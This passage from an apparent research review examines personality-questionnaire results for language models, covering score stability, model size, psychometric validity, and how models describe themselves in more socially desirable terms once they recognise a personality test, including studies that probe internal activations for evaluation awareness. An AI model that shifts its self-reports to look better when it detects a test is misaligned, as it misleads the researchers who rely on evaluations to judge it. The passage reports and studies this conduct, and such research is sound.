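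The reliability figures also leave out some of the instability. If a model declined an item or gave an invalid answer, the researchers asked again, up to five attempts in all. 13 per cent of items still ended without a valid answer, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the figure was 38 per cent. The main reliability statistic covers only items that a model answered in all five runs, so if a model rated an item in one run and declined it in the next, this did not lower its reliability score.

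That statistic is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than from repetition. It can't be compared directly with a standard deviation. Suppose repetition adds a variance of 0.1 in two models. If the variance between items is 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other, their intraclass correlations are 0.90 and 0.50, although their answers are equally steady. Extreme answers increase the variance between items, because a model that strongly agrees with some statements strongly disagrees with their opposites. A more extreme profile can therefore make a model look steadier on both statistics.

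Adding context to the prompt lowered stability in deployed systems too. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), describing a situation in the prompt lowered the intraclass correlation for a single test from 0.67 to 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.87 to 0.79 for Claude and from 0.96 to 0.86 for Gemini. Models can still keep their relative positions over repeated tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of a questionnaire written for language models.

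Simulated profiles can be very stable when the personas are distinct. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) assigned personas with low, moderate and high levels of ADHD symptoms to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Across 50 runs per condition, the persona explained 92.3 per cent of the variation in self-reported symptoms, and the choice among three equivalent prompt formats explained 0.5 per cent.

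This looks like the reverse of what Schwager and colleagues found in small models, but model size may not be the reason. The ADHD personas differed on what the questionnaire measured, while Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may have contained little information about the traits. When personas are far apart, even a sizeable prompt effect is a small share of the total variation in scores. The prompt still affected scores here, with the moderate persona averaging 15.1 out of 36 when described with numerical ratings and 21.1 when described in ordinary text.

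The spread of self-reports in this study also fits a ceiling effect. The standard deviation was smallest for the low persona (1.5) and the high one (2.6), and larger for the moderate persona (4.0) and the default profile (4.5). Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest instead that extreme descriptions give a model clearer guidance. Self-reports hardly changed within 18-turn conversations. For the high persona, they rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated the conversations as observers, and their average rating fell by 3.5 points over the same turns. A model's questionnaire score can therefore stay stable while its persona becomes less evident in what it writes.

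Comparisons within a product line give more direct evidence about size, even without parameter counts. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compares nano, mini and full-size models, though on gambles instead of personality items. The researchers asked 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, to choose between a sure number of tokens in a game and an even chance of winning 20 or nothing. They used the choices to estimate the sure amount that each model treated as equal in value to the gamble. In each generation, the estimates for larger versions varied less, both when the researchers repeated the prompt and when they changed features such as the order of the options.

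Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four frontier models. When they repeated the same prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.034 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved the estimate for Opus 5 by about 1.5 tokens and left the other three unchanged. Higher numbers on these measures mean less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although they describe it as the more stable model when discussing these figures.

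All four models ran with their developers' default reasoning settings, and in PERSIST reasoning mostly made answers less consistent. The type of task may explain the difference. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the newer models' consistency to their choosing the option with the higher expected value, which a model can work out by reasoning on every run. An item such as "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" can't be answered by a calculation like this, so near-perfect consistency on gambles may not extend to personality questionnaires.

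## Do larger models describe themselves in more desirable terms?

In PERSIST, the larger models' more extreme scores were also more flattering. As model size increased, average scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose (p = 0.001), while those for neuroticism and the three dark traits fell (p < 0.001). Tosato and colleagues describe this as a more prosocial profile and note that it takes the scores outside the usual human range. Their charts mark the human average and one standard deviation on either side. If people's scores are normally distributed, about one person in six scores above that band and one in six below it, so a score just outside it is not rare in people.

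A change in how readily models agree with test statements as they get larger could not produce this pattern by itself, because it would raise or lower openness and Machiavellianism scores together.

The p-values come from Spearman correlations, which compare the models' order by size with their order by score. The correlation would be the same whether agreeableness rose from 3.9 to 4.0 or from 3.0 to 4.9, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how much higher a 400B model would score than an 8B model. The correlations also pool several model families and generations, so part of the rise may come from differences in training.

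The trend applies to the models' default profile, which PERSIST measured with a plain assistant prompt. Playing a teacher further raised the models' scores on the positive traits. Playing a person with antisocial traits or schizophrenia lowered those scores and raised their scores on the negative traits.

Even the predicted direction can be wrong for a particular trait in newer models. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives average BFI scores over 20 runs for three generations of OpenAI models, alongside human norms.

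| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

Only conscientiousness rose substantially. Extraversion fell to about the human average, and the other three traits hardly changed, perhaps because they were already well on the desirable side in GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published these models' sizes, so the table compares model generations rather than parameter counts. Still, extending the PERSIST trend to these models would have given the wrong direction for extraversion.

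### The number of questions in a prompt

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear account of this bias in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches, varying the batch size from 1 question to 20, and started a new session for each batch so that a model could see only the items in the current prompt.

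GPT-4's scores became more desirable as the number of questions per prompt increased. Going from 1 question to 20 raised its conscientiousness score from 3.25 to 4.20 and lowered its neuroticism score from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which would move an average person past about 88 per cent of the population.

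Rewording the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference to the shift. Reversing every item by adding negations reduced it to 0.54 human standard deviations, while wording every item positively left it at 1.15. A tendency to agree may therefore contribute to the shift but does not account for all of it.

The researchers compared eight models using batches of 1 and 10 questions.

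| Model | Average shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 |

Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models show more bias. Their evidence is better for recency than for size. Both Llama models have 70B parameters, so size cannot explain why the shift was five times as large in the newer one. The Claude 3 models are the only smaller and larger pair from the same generation, and Anthropic has not published their parameter counts. None of the eight models has a published size below 70B, so the table provides no direct evidence about small models.

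A later experiment with a similar design often found larger shifts in the smaller model. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) had four models answer questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle as "a random member of the public". Each model answered the items one at a time and then all together, with 100 runs of each. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the items together made the answers significantly more desirable.

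On the anxiety scale, which runs to 21, scores fell by 8.2 points for GPT-4o mini and 5.4 for GPT-4o, and by 5.7 for o1-mini and 3.2 for o1. The smaller model in each pair also shifted more towards the desirable end on depression and lifestyle, but the larger one shifted more on alcohol use. O'Malley concludes that size alone does not determine which model shifts more. The models answered these health questions in an assigned role, so the result doesn't contradict Salecha and colleagues on the Big Five, but it makes a general rule about size less likely.

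O'Malley also points out that a longer prompt could change the answers without the model identifying a test, for example by moving the output towards a clinical style. Items presented alone might also draw answers near the middle of the scale because the model has so little context. GPT-4's one-question scores in the earlier experiment fit this explanation, as all five lay between 2.87 and 3.64. But the results on the alcohol scale, which has a maximum score of 40, do not fit it. The isolated answers added up to about 3 for the GPT-4o models and 12 to 13 for the o1 models, all well below the middle.

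The number of questions per prompt affects comparisons between models. Moving from 1 to 10 questions shifted Claude 3 Haiku's scores by an average of 0.22 points and Opus's by 0.41. Putting more questions in each prompt would therefore make Opus, the larger model, look about 0.19 points more desirable relative to Haiku.

### Training towards a helpful assistant

Developers train chat models to be helpful and polite. A model that answered a questionnaire in the same manner would score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, a Neuroscience News summary of the 2024 study, Salecha attributes the bias to the final stage of training, in which models learn from human preferences.

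The difference between the two Llama models is compatible with this explanation, because they differ in training but not in size. But Llama 2's chat version was also trained on human preferences, and its shift was the smallest of the eight. Such training doesn't always produce a large shift, and how much a model receives, or by what method, may matter more than whether it receives any. This training could explain the PERSIST trend only if larger models received more of it or learned more from it, and PERSIST doesn't separate these possibilities from other differences between the models. Zierahn and colleagues test the explanation more directly by comparing base models with tuned versions of the same size.

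Training also doesn't explain the effect of batch size. GPT-4 had the same training in both cases, yet its scores were close to the midpoint when it was given 1 question and clearly flattering when it was given 20. If training gave the model a desirable profile, something in the longer prompt caused the model to show it.

### Recognition of the test

Salecha and colleagues argue that the models infer from the longer prompt that they are taking a personality test. When asked for the source of five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. The last two also shifted fairly little, although GPT-3.5 shifted more than PaLM 2 despite being worse at identifying the survey.

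The researchers also told GPT-4 outright that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even with one question per prompt, this changed its scores about as much as presenting five questions together did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because the model and the number of questions stayed the same.

But a better ability to recognise tests cannot explain why scores became more desirable with size in PERSIST. The first prompt in every run announced a "psychological evaluation", so even the smallest models didn't have to infer that they were being tested. Larger models might still have responded more strongly to the announcement.

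Researchers disagree about whether larger models are better at recognizing tests in general. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition in activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. At each layer of a model, they subtracted the average activations for prompts about ordinary use from those for prompts about being tested. They then checked how well this difference separated 400 new prompts of the two kinds.

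The researchers measured separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 means no separation, so they used the distance from 0.5. Across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters, this distance rose with size along a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies the distance by the same factor. Of the models they list in the four families they analysed, only Llama 3.1 70B has more than 27B parameters, so the upper end of the curve relies heavily on one model. They excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of earlier reports that these models had been trained on test data.

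*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found that AUROC did not rise steadily with model size. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.660 at 9B and 0.586 at 27B. In Qwen 2.5, it peaked at 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B and was 0.730 at 32B. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

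Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 77.0 per cent at 2B to 50.7 per cent at 27B, which is close to guessing. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUROC (0.873) but was only 50.8 per cent accurate on the 60 per cent of its replies that Manek could interpret. A clear difference inside a model may barely show in its answers, so internal measurements alone cannot establish that recognising a test changes a model's trait scores.

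Larger models may also use different clues to recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six models from 1B to 14B classify prompts as tests or ordinary use and explain their decisions. In models under 5B, over 90 per cent of the stated reasons concerned the prompt's format or artificial-looking details. In the 12B and 14B models, this share fell to about 60 per cent, while about 35 per cent of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or recall of known tests. A model's stated reasons may not match how it actually made its decision.

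If the same pattern holds for personality tests, a small model may recognize one from its format alone, a list of statements with a rating scale. Disguising the format would then hide the test better from small models than from larger ones. But none of these three studies used personality questionnaires or measured whether recognizing a test made the models describe themselves in more flattering terms.

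### Memorised questionnaires

The models' training data may also have included the questionnaires and their scoring rules. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on the BFI, the Short Dark Triad and two questionnaires about values and morals. The models had to fill in a keyword missing from each item, match items to traits, and choose answers that would produce a given score. The table shows results for three families, averaged over the four questionnaires. F1 is an accuracy measure that reaches 1 when every match is correct.

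| Model | Keywords correctly supplied | Items matched to traits (F1) | Average error in reaching a target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 33% | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28% | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33% | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35% | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42% | 0.96 | 0.76 |

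The average F1 across the 21 models was 0.95. Han and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the questionnaires increases with model size until it reaches a ceiling. Llama 3.1 is a partial exception, because its 405B model was better than the 70B model at matching items to traits but worse at applying the scoring rules and reaching target scores.

A high F1 isn't strong evidence of memorisation, because anyone who knows what extraversion means can connect it with "is talkative" without having seen the questionnaire. Supplying a missing keyword is better evidence. GPT-5 did this far more often than its smaller versions, but in Qwen3 the rate rose only from 28 to 33 per cent between 14B and 235B.

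The target-score results show that most of these models can control their scores when asked to. For comparison, always choosing the middle of a five-point scale would give an average error of 1.33 for targets of 1, 3 and 5. But each prompt specified the target, so the results don't show that models aim for desirable scores without being asked.

The effect that Salecha and colleagues found also doesn't depend on memorised wording, since it was similar with reworded items. Qwen3 14B matched items to traits almost as well as the 235B model, so knowing which trait an item measures can hardly explain a continuing rise in desirable scores above 14B. It might explain some of the rise among smaller models, but Han and colleagues tested no open-weight model smaller than 14B.

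### Choosing between equally flattering statements

A different answer format can reduce the bias, but it doesn't show what causes it. In desirability-matched forced choice, the model compares two statements that are about equally desirable but measure different traits. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a Big Five test from 30 such pairs. One pair is "Respect others" (agreeableness) and "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism), and another is two unflattering statements, "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties". The model indicates on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better.

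The researchers matched the statements using desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each rated every statement 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. Within the final pairs, the two statements' ratings differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most. In a separate check of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

Simply counting how often the model chooses each trait would not give usable scores. Every choice in favour of one trait counts against another, so no model could score high on all five. Okada and colleagues instead estimate trait levels from the strength of the preference between two statements:

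$$\eta = \frac{a_R\theta_R - a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here θ_L and θ_R are the respondent's levels of the traits measured by the left and right statements. Each *a* measures how strongly a statement reflects its trait, and is negative for a reverse-keyed item. A positive η favours the right statement and a negative η the left. If a bias towards flattering answers adds the same amount to both statements, it cancels out in the subtraction. On an ordinary rating scale, that amount would remain in the score.

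To test the format, the researchers gave nine models 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. They told each model to answer once honestly and once to make a very good impression. Trying to make a good impression shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but for only 4 with forced choice.

The forced-choice test was also less accurate at measuring the personas. Its estimated scores usually correlated less strongly with the assigned profiles than the rating scores did, although most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above, which the researchers consider acceptable. Some of this loss may be because the forced-choice test collected 30 answers and the rating version 60. Having fewer answers could also exaggerate the benefit, because it makes the scores noisier, which increases the standard deviation of the changes and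 so reduces the measured effect.

The nine models were three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All are closed models of undisclosed size. Larger versions sometimes, but not always, showed less bias with forced choice. The results don't show whether forced choice works on small open-weight models.

The experiment also measured how models responded to instructions, not the bias in their default profiles. If a model's "honest" answers were already too flattering, subtracting them from the answers meant to impress would remove that part of the bias. Comparing scores with the assigned profiles might not reveal it either, because raising every persona's score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Testing several sizes of one model family in both formats, without personas, would show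 how much of the rise in PERSIST remains when the model cannot simply choose the more flattering answer.

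## Do larger models pass the standard checks on a personality test?

Larger models get steadier and more flattering scores, but those scores still have to pass the usual checks of reliability and validity before anyone can read them as traits. Serapio-García and colleagues ran these checks on models from 7B to 540B parameters. Their preprint appeared in 2023, and a later version covers 18 models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, in 2025, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* from St John's College, Cambridge.

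In the preprint, larger instruction-tuned models mostly do better on the standard checks than smaller ones. But these results concern simulated profiles, and studies of how test items group into traits report much less favourable results.

### How 1,250 prompts become respondents

To correlate two tests, researchers need many respondents who have taken both. Serapio-García and colleagues treated each of their 1,250 combinations of self-description, introductory phrase and rating-scale wording as a respondent. They gave each model the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and the criterion tests, 419 items in total, under every combination, which produced 523,750 answers per model.

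Under a combination that includes the gardener's self-description, for example, the model gets one extraversion score on the IPIP-NEO and another on the BFI. Each of the other 1,249 combinations gives another pair of scores, and the convergent correlation for extraversion is the correlation across all 1,250 pairs. A high value means that prompts which raise one score tend to raise the other. It is not evidence about the model's default profile, because a correlation can't be calculated from a single pair of extraversion scores.

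These respondents are also less independent than 1,250 people would be, because each of the 50 self-descriptions appears 25 times. The average convergent correlations for Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, were 0.69 at 8B, 0.87 at 62B and 0.90 at 540B. As a rough guide, with only 50 independent respondents, the 95 per cent intervals for single correlations of these sizes would be 0.51 to 0.81, 0.78 to 0.92 and 0.83 to 0.94. The gain from 8B to 62B would still be fairly clear, but the gain from 62B to 540B would not.

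### Reliability and validity by size

Serapio-García and colleagues accept a scale as reliable only if Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega all reach 0.70. For convergent validity, they look for correlations of at least 0.60 between the two tests of a trait. For discriminant validity, they compare that correlation with the correlations between different traits:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{conv}} - \overline{|r_{\text{disc}}|}$$

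The second term is the average absolute correlation between different traits. If IPIP-NEO extraversion correlates at 0.85 with BFI extraversion and at 0.40 on average with the other four BFI traits, Δ is 0.45. The researchers require an average Δ of at least 0.40.

| Instruction-tuned model | Alpha across the five traits | Same trait, two tests | Different traits | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
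| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | mostly 0.90 or more | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
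| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The preprint's summary table differs from its detailed results for two of these models. It lists a convergent correlation of 0.82 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, and its Δ values for that model (0.39) and GPT-4o mini (0.38) fall below the standard. In the detailed results, 0.39 and 0.38 are the average correlations between different traits, so the summary table probably repeats the wrong column. The values reported earlier come from the detailed results, in which both models pass.

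None of the models under 15B meets the discriminant standard. Mixtral does, but it is small only if you count just its active parameters. Small models' scores still contain some information about the traits. Flan-PaLM 8B had a convergent correlation above 0.80 for neuroticism but below 0.40 for openness, so its average of 0.69 describes neither trait well. A researcher limited to that model would have much better grounds for using its neuroticism scores than its openness scores.

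Two tests can also have a high convergent correlation but differ on the level of a trait, because a correlation ignores differences in averages. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8B to 62B and 540B, its median agreeableness score on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.67 and 3.89. On the IPIP-NEO, only extraversion and conscientiousness rose noticeably, even though agreeableness scores on the two questionnaires were closely correlated across simulated people. The rise in desirable scores with size may therefore depend partly on the questionnaire.

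### Why tuning matters more than size

Base models failed these checks at every size. The average convergent correlation for Llama 2 was −0.01 at 7B, −0.01 at 13B and 0.00 at 70B, but instruction tuning raised it to 0.59 for the 7B model. The correlation was 0.05 for PaLM 62B, compared with 0.87 for the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM of the same size.

The base version of PaLM 62B also shows why the researchers required three reliability statistics. Its omega was above 0.99 for every trait, so anyone who relied on omega alone would have accepted the scores, but its alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

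The design of the test favours tuned models. Each prompt is an instruction to respond in a way that matches a description, and a base model is not trained to follow such instructions. If the description has little effect on the answers, the scores hardly vary in any systematic way, so the two tests' scores will correlate only weakly. The near-zero correlations therefore show that base models did not simulate these people in response to this prompt. They might do better with a different format, such as a dialogue to continue.

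Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee a good result either. Among tuned models with 7B to 8B parameters, the convergent correlation was 0.28 for Mistral Instruct, 0.59 for Llama 2-Chat and 0.69 for Flan-PaLM. That range of 0.41 is nearly twice Flan-PaLM's gain from 8B to 540B, so one small model's result is a poor guide even to other small models.

### Does validity stop improving?

Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that convergent and discriminant validity may plateau once models are large enough. They point out that Δ is similar between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and between the two larger Flan-PaLM models.

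The plateau is clearer for convergent validity. Flan-PaLM's convergent correlation rose by 0.18 when the model grew about eightfold, from 8B to 62B parameters, but by only 0.03 when it grew about ninefold, from 62B to 540B. The average correlation between different traits, however, stayed at 0.46 from 8B to 62B and fell to 0.39 at 540B. Llama 2-Chat's convergent correlation did not rise after 13B, but its correlation between different traits fell from 0.54 to 0.39. In both families, the traits were still becoming more distinct at the largest size tested.

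Measurement error could also produce a plateau. If the errors in two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests cannot exceed

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

where *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Suppose the IPIP-NEO has a reliability of 0.97 and the much shorter BFI has one of 0.85. The highest possible correlation is then 0.91, so a model that scored 0.90 could hardly improve on this check, however much better it became at simulating people.

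Better training may have some of the same effect as greater size. Flan-PaLMChilla has 62B parameters, like the middle Flan-PaLM model, but its developers trained it with a method designed to use computation more efficiently. Its Δ was 0.48, close to the 0.51 of Flan-PaLM 540B. The 540B model is the only one in the study publicly known to have more than 100B parameters, so the evidence for a plateau among large models comes from one model family and two OpenAI models of unknown size.

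### Correlations with other measures

Size had a less consistent effect on criterion validity. As instruction-tuned models got larger, their extraversion and neuroticism scores correlated with positive and negative emotions more as they do in people. The expected link between agreeableness and low aggression depended more on size than on tuning in the PaLM models, but more on tuning in Llama 2 and Mixtral.

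Conscientiousness results didn't follow a consistent trend with model size. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. Flan-PaLM 540B had the strongest correlations overall, at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. But Llama 2-Chat 7B had a higher correlation with achievement (0.51) than the 13B and 70B versions, and GPT-4o mini had slightly higher correlations with achievement and security than GPT-4o. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that criterion validity depends largely on training and less consistently on size.

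Under their standard, a model passes this check if its correlations match or exceed those found in people. A correlation far above the human one therefore counts as a success, although it could mean that the model exaggerates the relationship. For example, a model that treated conscientious people as good at everything and careless people as bad at everything would do very well.

### Do the items form five traits?

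A test can pass these checks even if its items don't group into the Big Five. Each IPIP-NEO trait score is an average of 60 answers, which can hide many items that don't work as intended. Factor analysis is used on the individual answers to find a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain which answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire works as intended, each item has a high loading on the factor for its own trait and loadings near zero on the others.

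Serapio-García and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 13 models whose data were suitable. They regard the results as exploratory, because repeating the same 50 descriptions doesn't produce the random variation between individuals that factor analysis needs. More than 72 per cent of items loaded on the expected factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45 per cent in Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral had passed the convergent and discriminant checks, so a model can pass them without a human-like item structure.

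The researchers also correlated each factor with the ordinary score for the trait of the same name in four of the strongest models. The average correlation in each model was between 0.62 and 0.73, but even in these models some factors were only weakly related to their traits. The correlation for extraversion was 0.19 in Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.41 in GPT-4o, and the correlation for neuroticism was 0.38 in Flan-PaLM 540B.

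In the first experiment of a more critical 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat 70B a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without personas. For each model, they reversed the answers to the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of these reversed answers from the average answer to the forward-keyed items. Someone who answers consistently should score about zero, and someone who always chooses 5 would score 4.

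GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. A model would score 1.5 if it rated statements such as "I am extraverted" at 4.0 and opposite statements such as "I am introverted" at 3.5, because the 3.5 becomes 2.5 when reversed. Both models' scores were very unusual among the 1,015,342 people in the comparison sample (p < 0.005). GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of those people but not a statistically significant difference. This experiment tested default profiles, so it doesn't contradict the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found in simulated profiles.

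In their second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave the same three models the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, and collected 100 completed questionnaires under each condition. They assigned personas and presented the items either in separate prompts or in one conversation. They also tried fixing the first answer instead of assigning a persona. No model reproduced the human pattern of five groups of items under any condition, though GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent.

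The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which they specified in advance which items belong to which trait and measured how well the data fit. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_M - df_M}{\chi^2_B - df_B}$$

Here χ² measures how far a statistical model's predictions are from the observed relationships between items, and *df* is the model's degrees of freedom. *M* stands for the proposed structure and *B* for a baseline in which no items are related. A CFI of 0.58 means that the proposed structure removes 58 per cent of the baseline's misfit. Researchers usually look for a CFI of at least 0.95.

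The table gives results with personas. Where there are two figures, the first is for separate prompts and the second for a single conversation.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.94 | 0.87 |
| CFI, one trait at a time | 0.51, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.79 |
| CFI, each trait with three subscales | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.46, 0.61 | 0.90 |
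| CFI, all five traits together | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.71 |

People also fall below 0.95 in every row, so missing that threshold doesn't show that a model answers differently from people. GPT-4's fit was almost as good as people's when the researchers analysed one trait at a time. But dividing each trait into its three subscales raised the human fit to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to between 0.50 and 0.55. The five-trait comparison is less direct because the human figure comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

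In the single conversation, Llama 2 had the highest alpha of any model (0.94), but the five-trait structure fitted its answers poorly. Sühr and colleagues argue that neither alpha nor omega can be interpreted as reliability when the assumed structure doesn't fit, since items may be consistent with each other for some reason other than the trait. A habit of choosing similar answers is one such reason.

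The poor fit also ruled out the usual test of measurement invariance, because comparing loadings and intercepts makes sense only if the structure fits acceptably within each group. That test is the first step towards comparing trait levels between models.

### How personas and questionnaires change the result

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, by Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), shows that the results depend heavily on the personas. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI and eight scales measuring emotion, aggression and creativity. As personas, they used 150 short self-descriptions like those in the PaLM experiments and 1,000 demographic profiles of real people from a BBC survey, including age, education, occupation and income.

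With the self-descriptions as personas, all 13 scales had an alpha of at least 0.70 in GPT-4, and 11 did in GPT-3.5. With the demographic profiles, only four scales reached 0.70 in GPT-4 and three in GPT-3.5. The models and questions were the same, so the difference came from the personas.

A likely reason is that demographic details don't tell a model much about personality. Reliability can be written as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents:

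$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here σ²_T is the variance in the trait and σ²_E is the variance due to error. If the error variance is 0.10, reliability is 0.83 when the trait variance across personas is 0.50, but only 0.50 when it is 0.10, even though the model's answers are equally precise in both cases. Real accountants of the same age and income differ widely in how anxious they are, but a model given only these facts may simulate much the same accountant each time.

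The short self-descriptions sometimes reveal personality directly. One used by Serapio-García and colleagues includes "I'm usually very shy", and another mentions depression and anxiety. Such details help separate simulated people on extraversion and neuroticism. Other details could affect several traits at once. For example, one simulated person likes to blame others for mistakes they made themselves. A model might give this person low scores on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, which would strengthen the correlation between the two traits. Petrov and colleagues found that traits correlated much more strongly in models given the self-descriptions than in people.

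GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with these self-descriptions. Its answers were spread across the scale roughly as people's are, while most of GPT-3.5's were 3, the midpoint. But the researchers considered even GPT-4's data only promising, and item loadings were generally weaker for both models than for people. With the demographic profiles, the five-factor analysis of GPT-4's answers failed, probably because the traits overlapped too much. These results fit the idea that more capable models better reproduce the structure of human answers, but they can't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count and GPT-4 also belongs to a later generation.

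Differences in personas can't explain every disagreement, because Sühr and colleagues took their personas from the preprint by Serapio-García and colleagues yet found lower reliability and poor factor structure. They suggest that the 300-item IPIP-NEO may suit language models better than the BFI-2, partly because longer tests tend to be more reliable, or that PaLM may be better at simulating a population. The two groups also ran different checks, and two scores for the same trait can correlate at 0.80 even when many of the items behind them load on the wrong factors.

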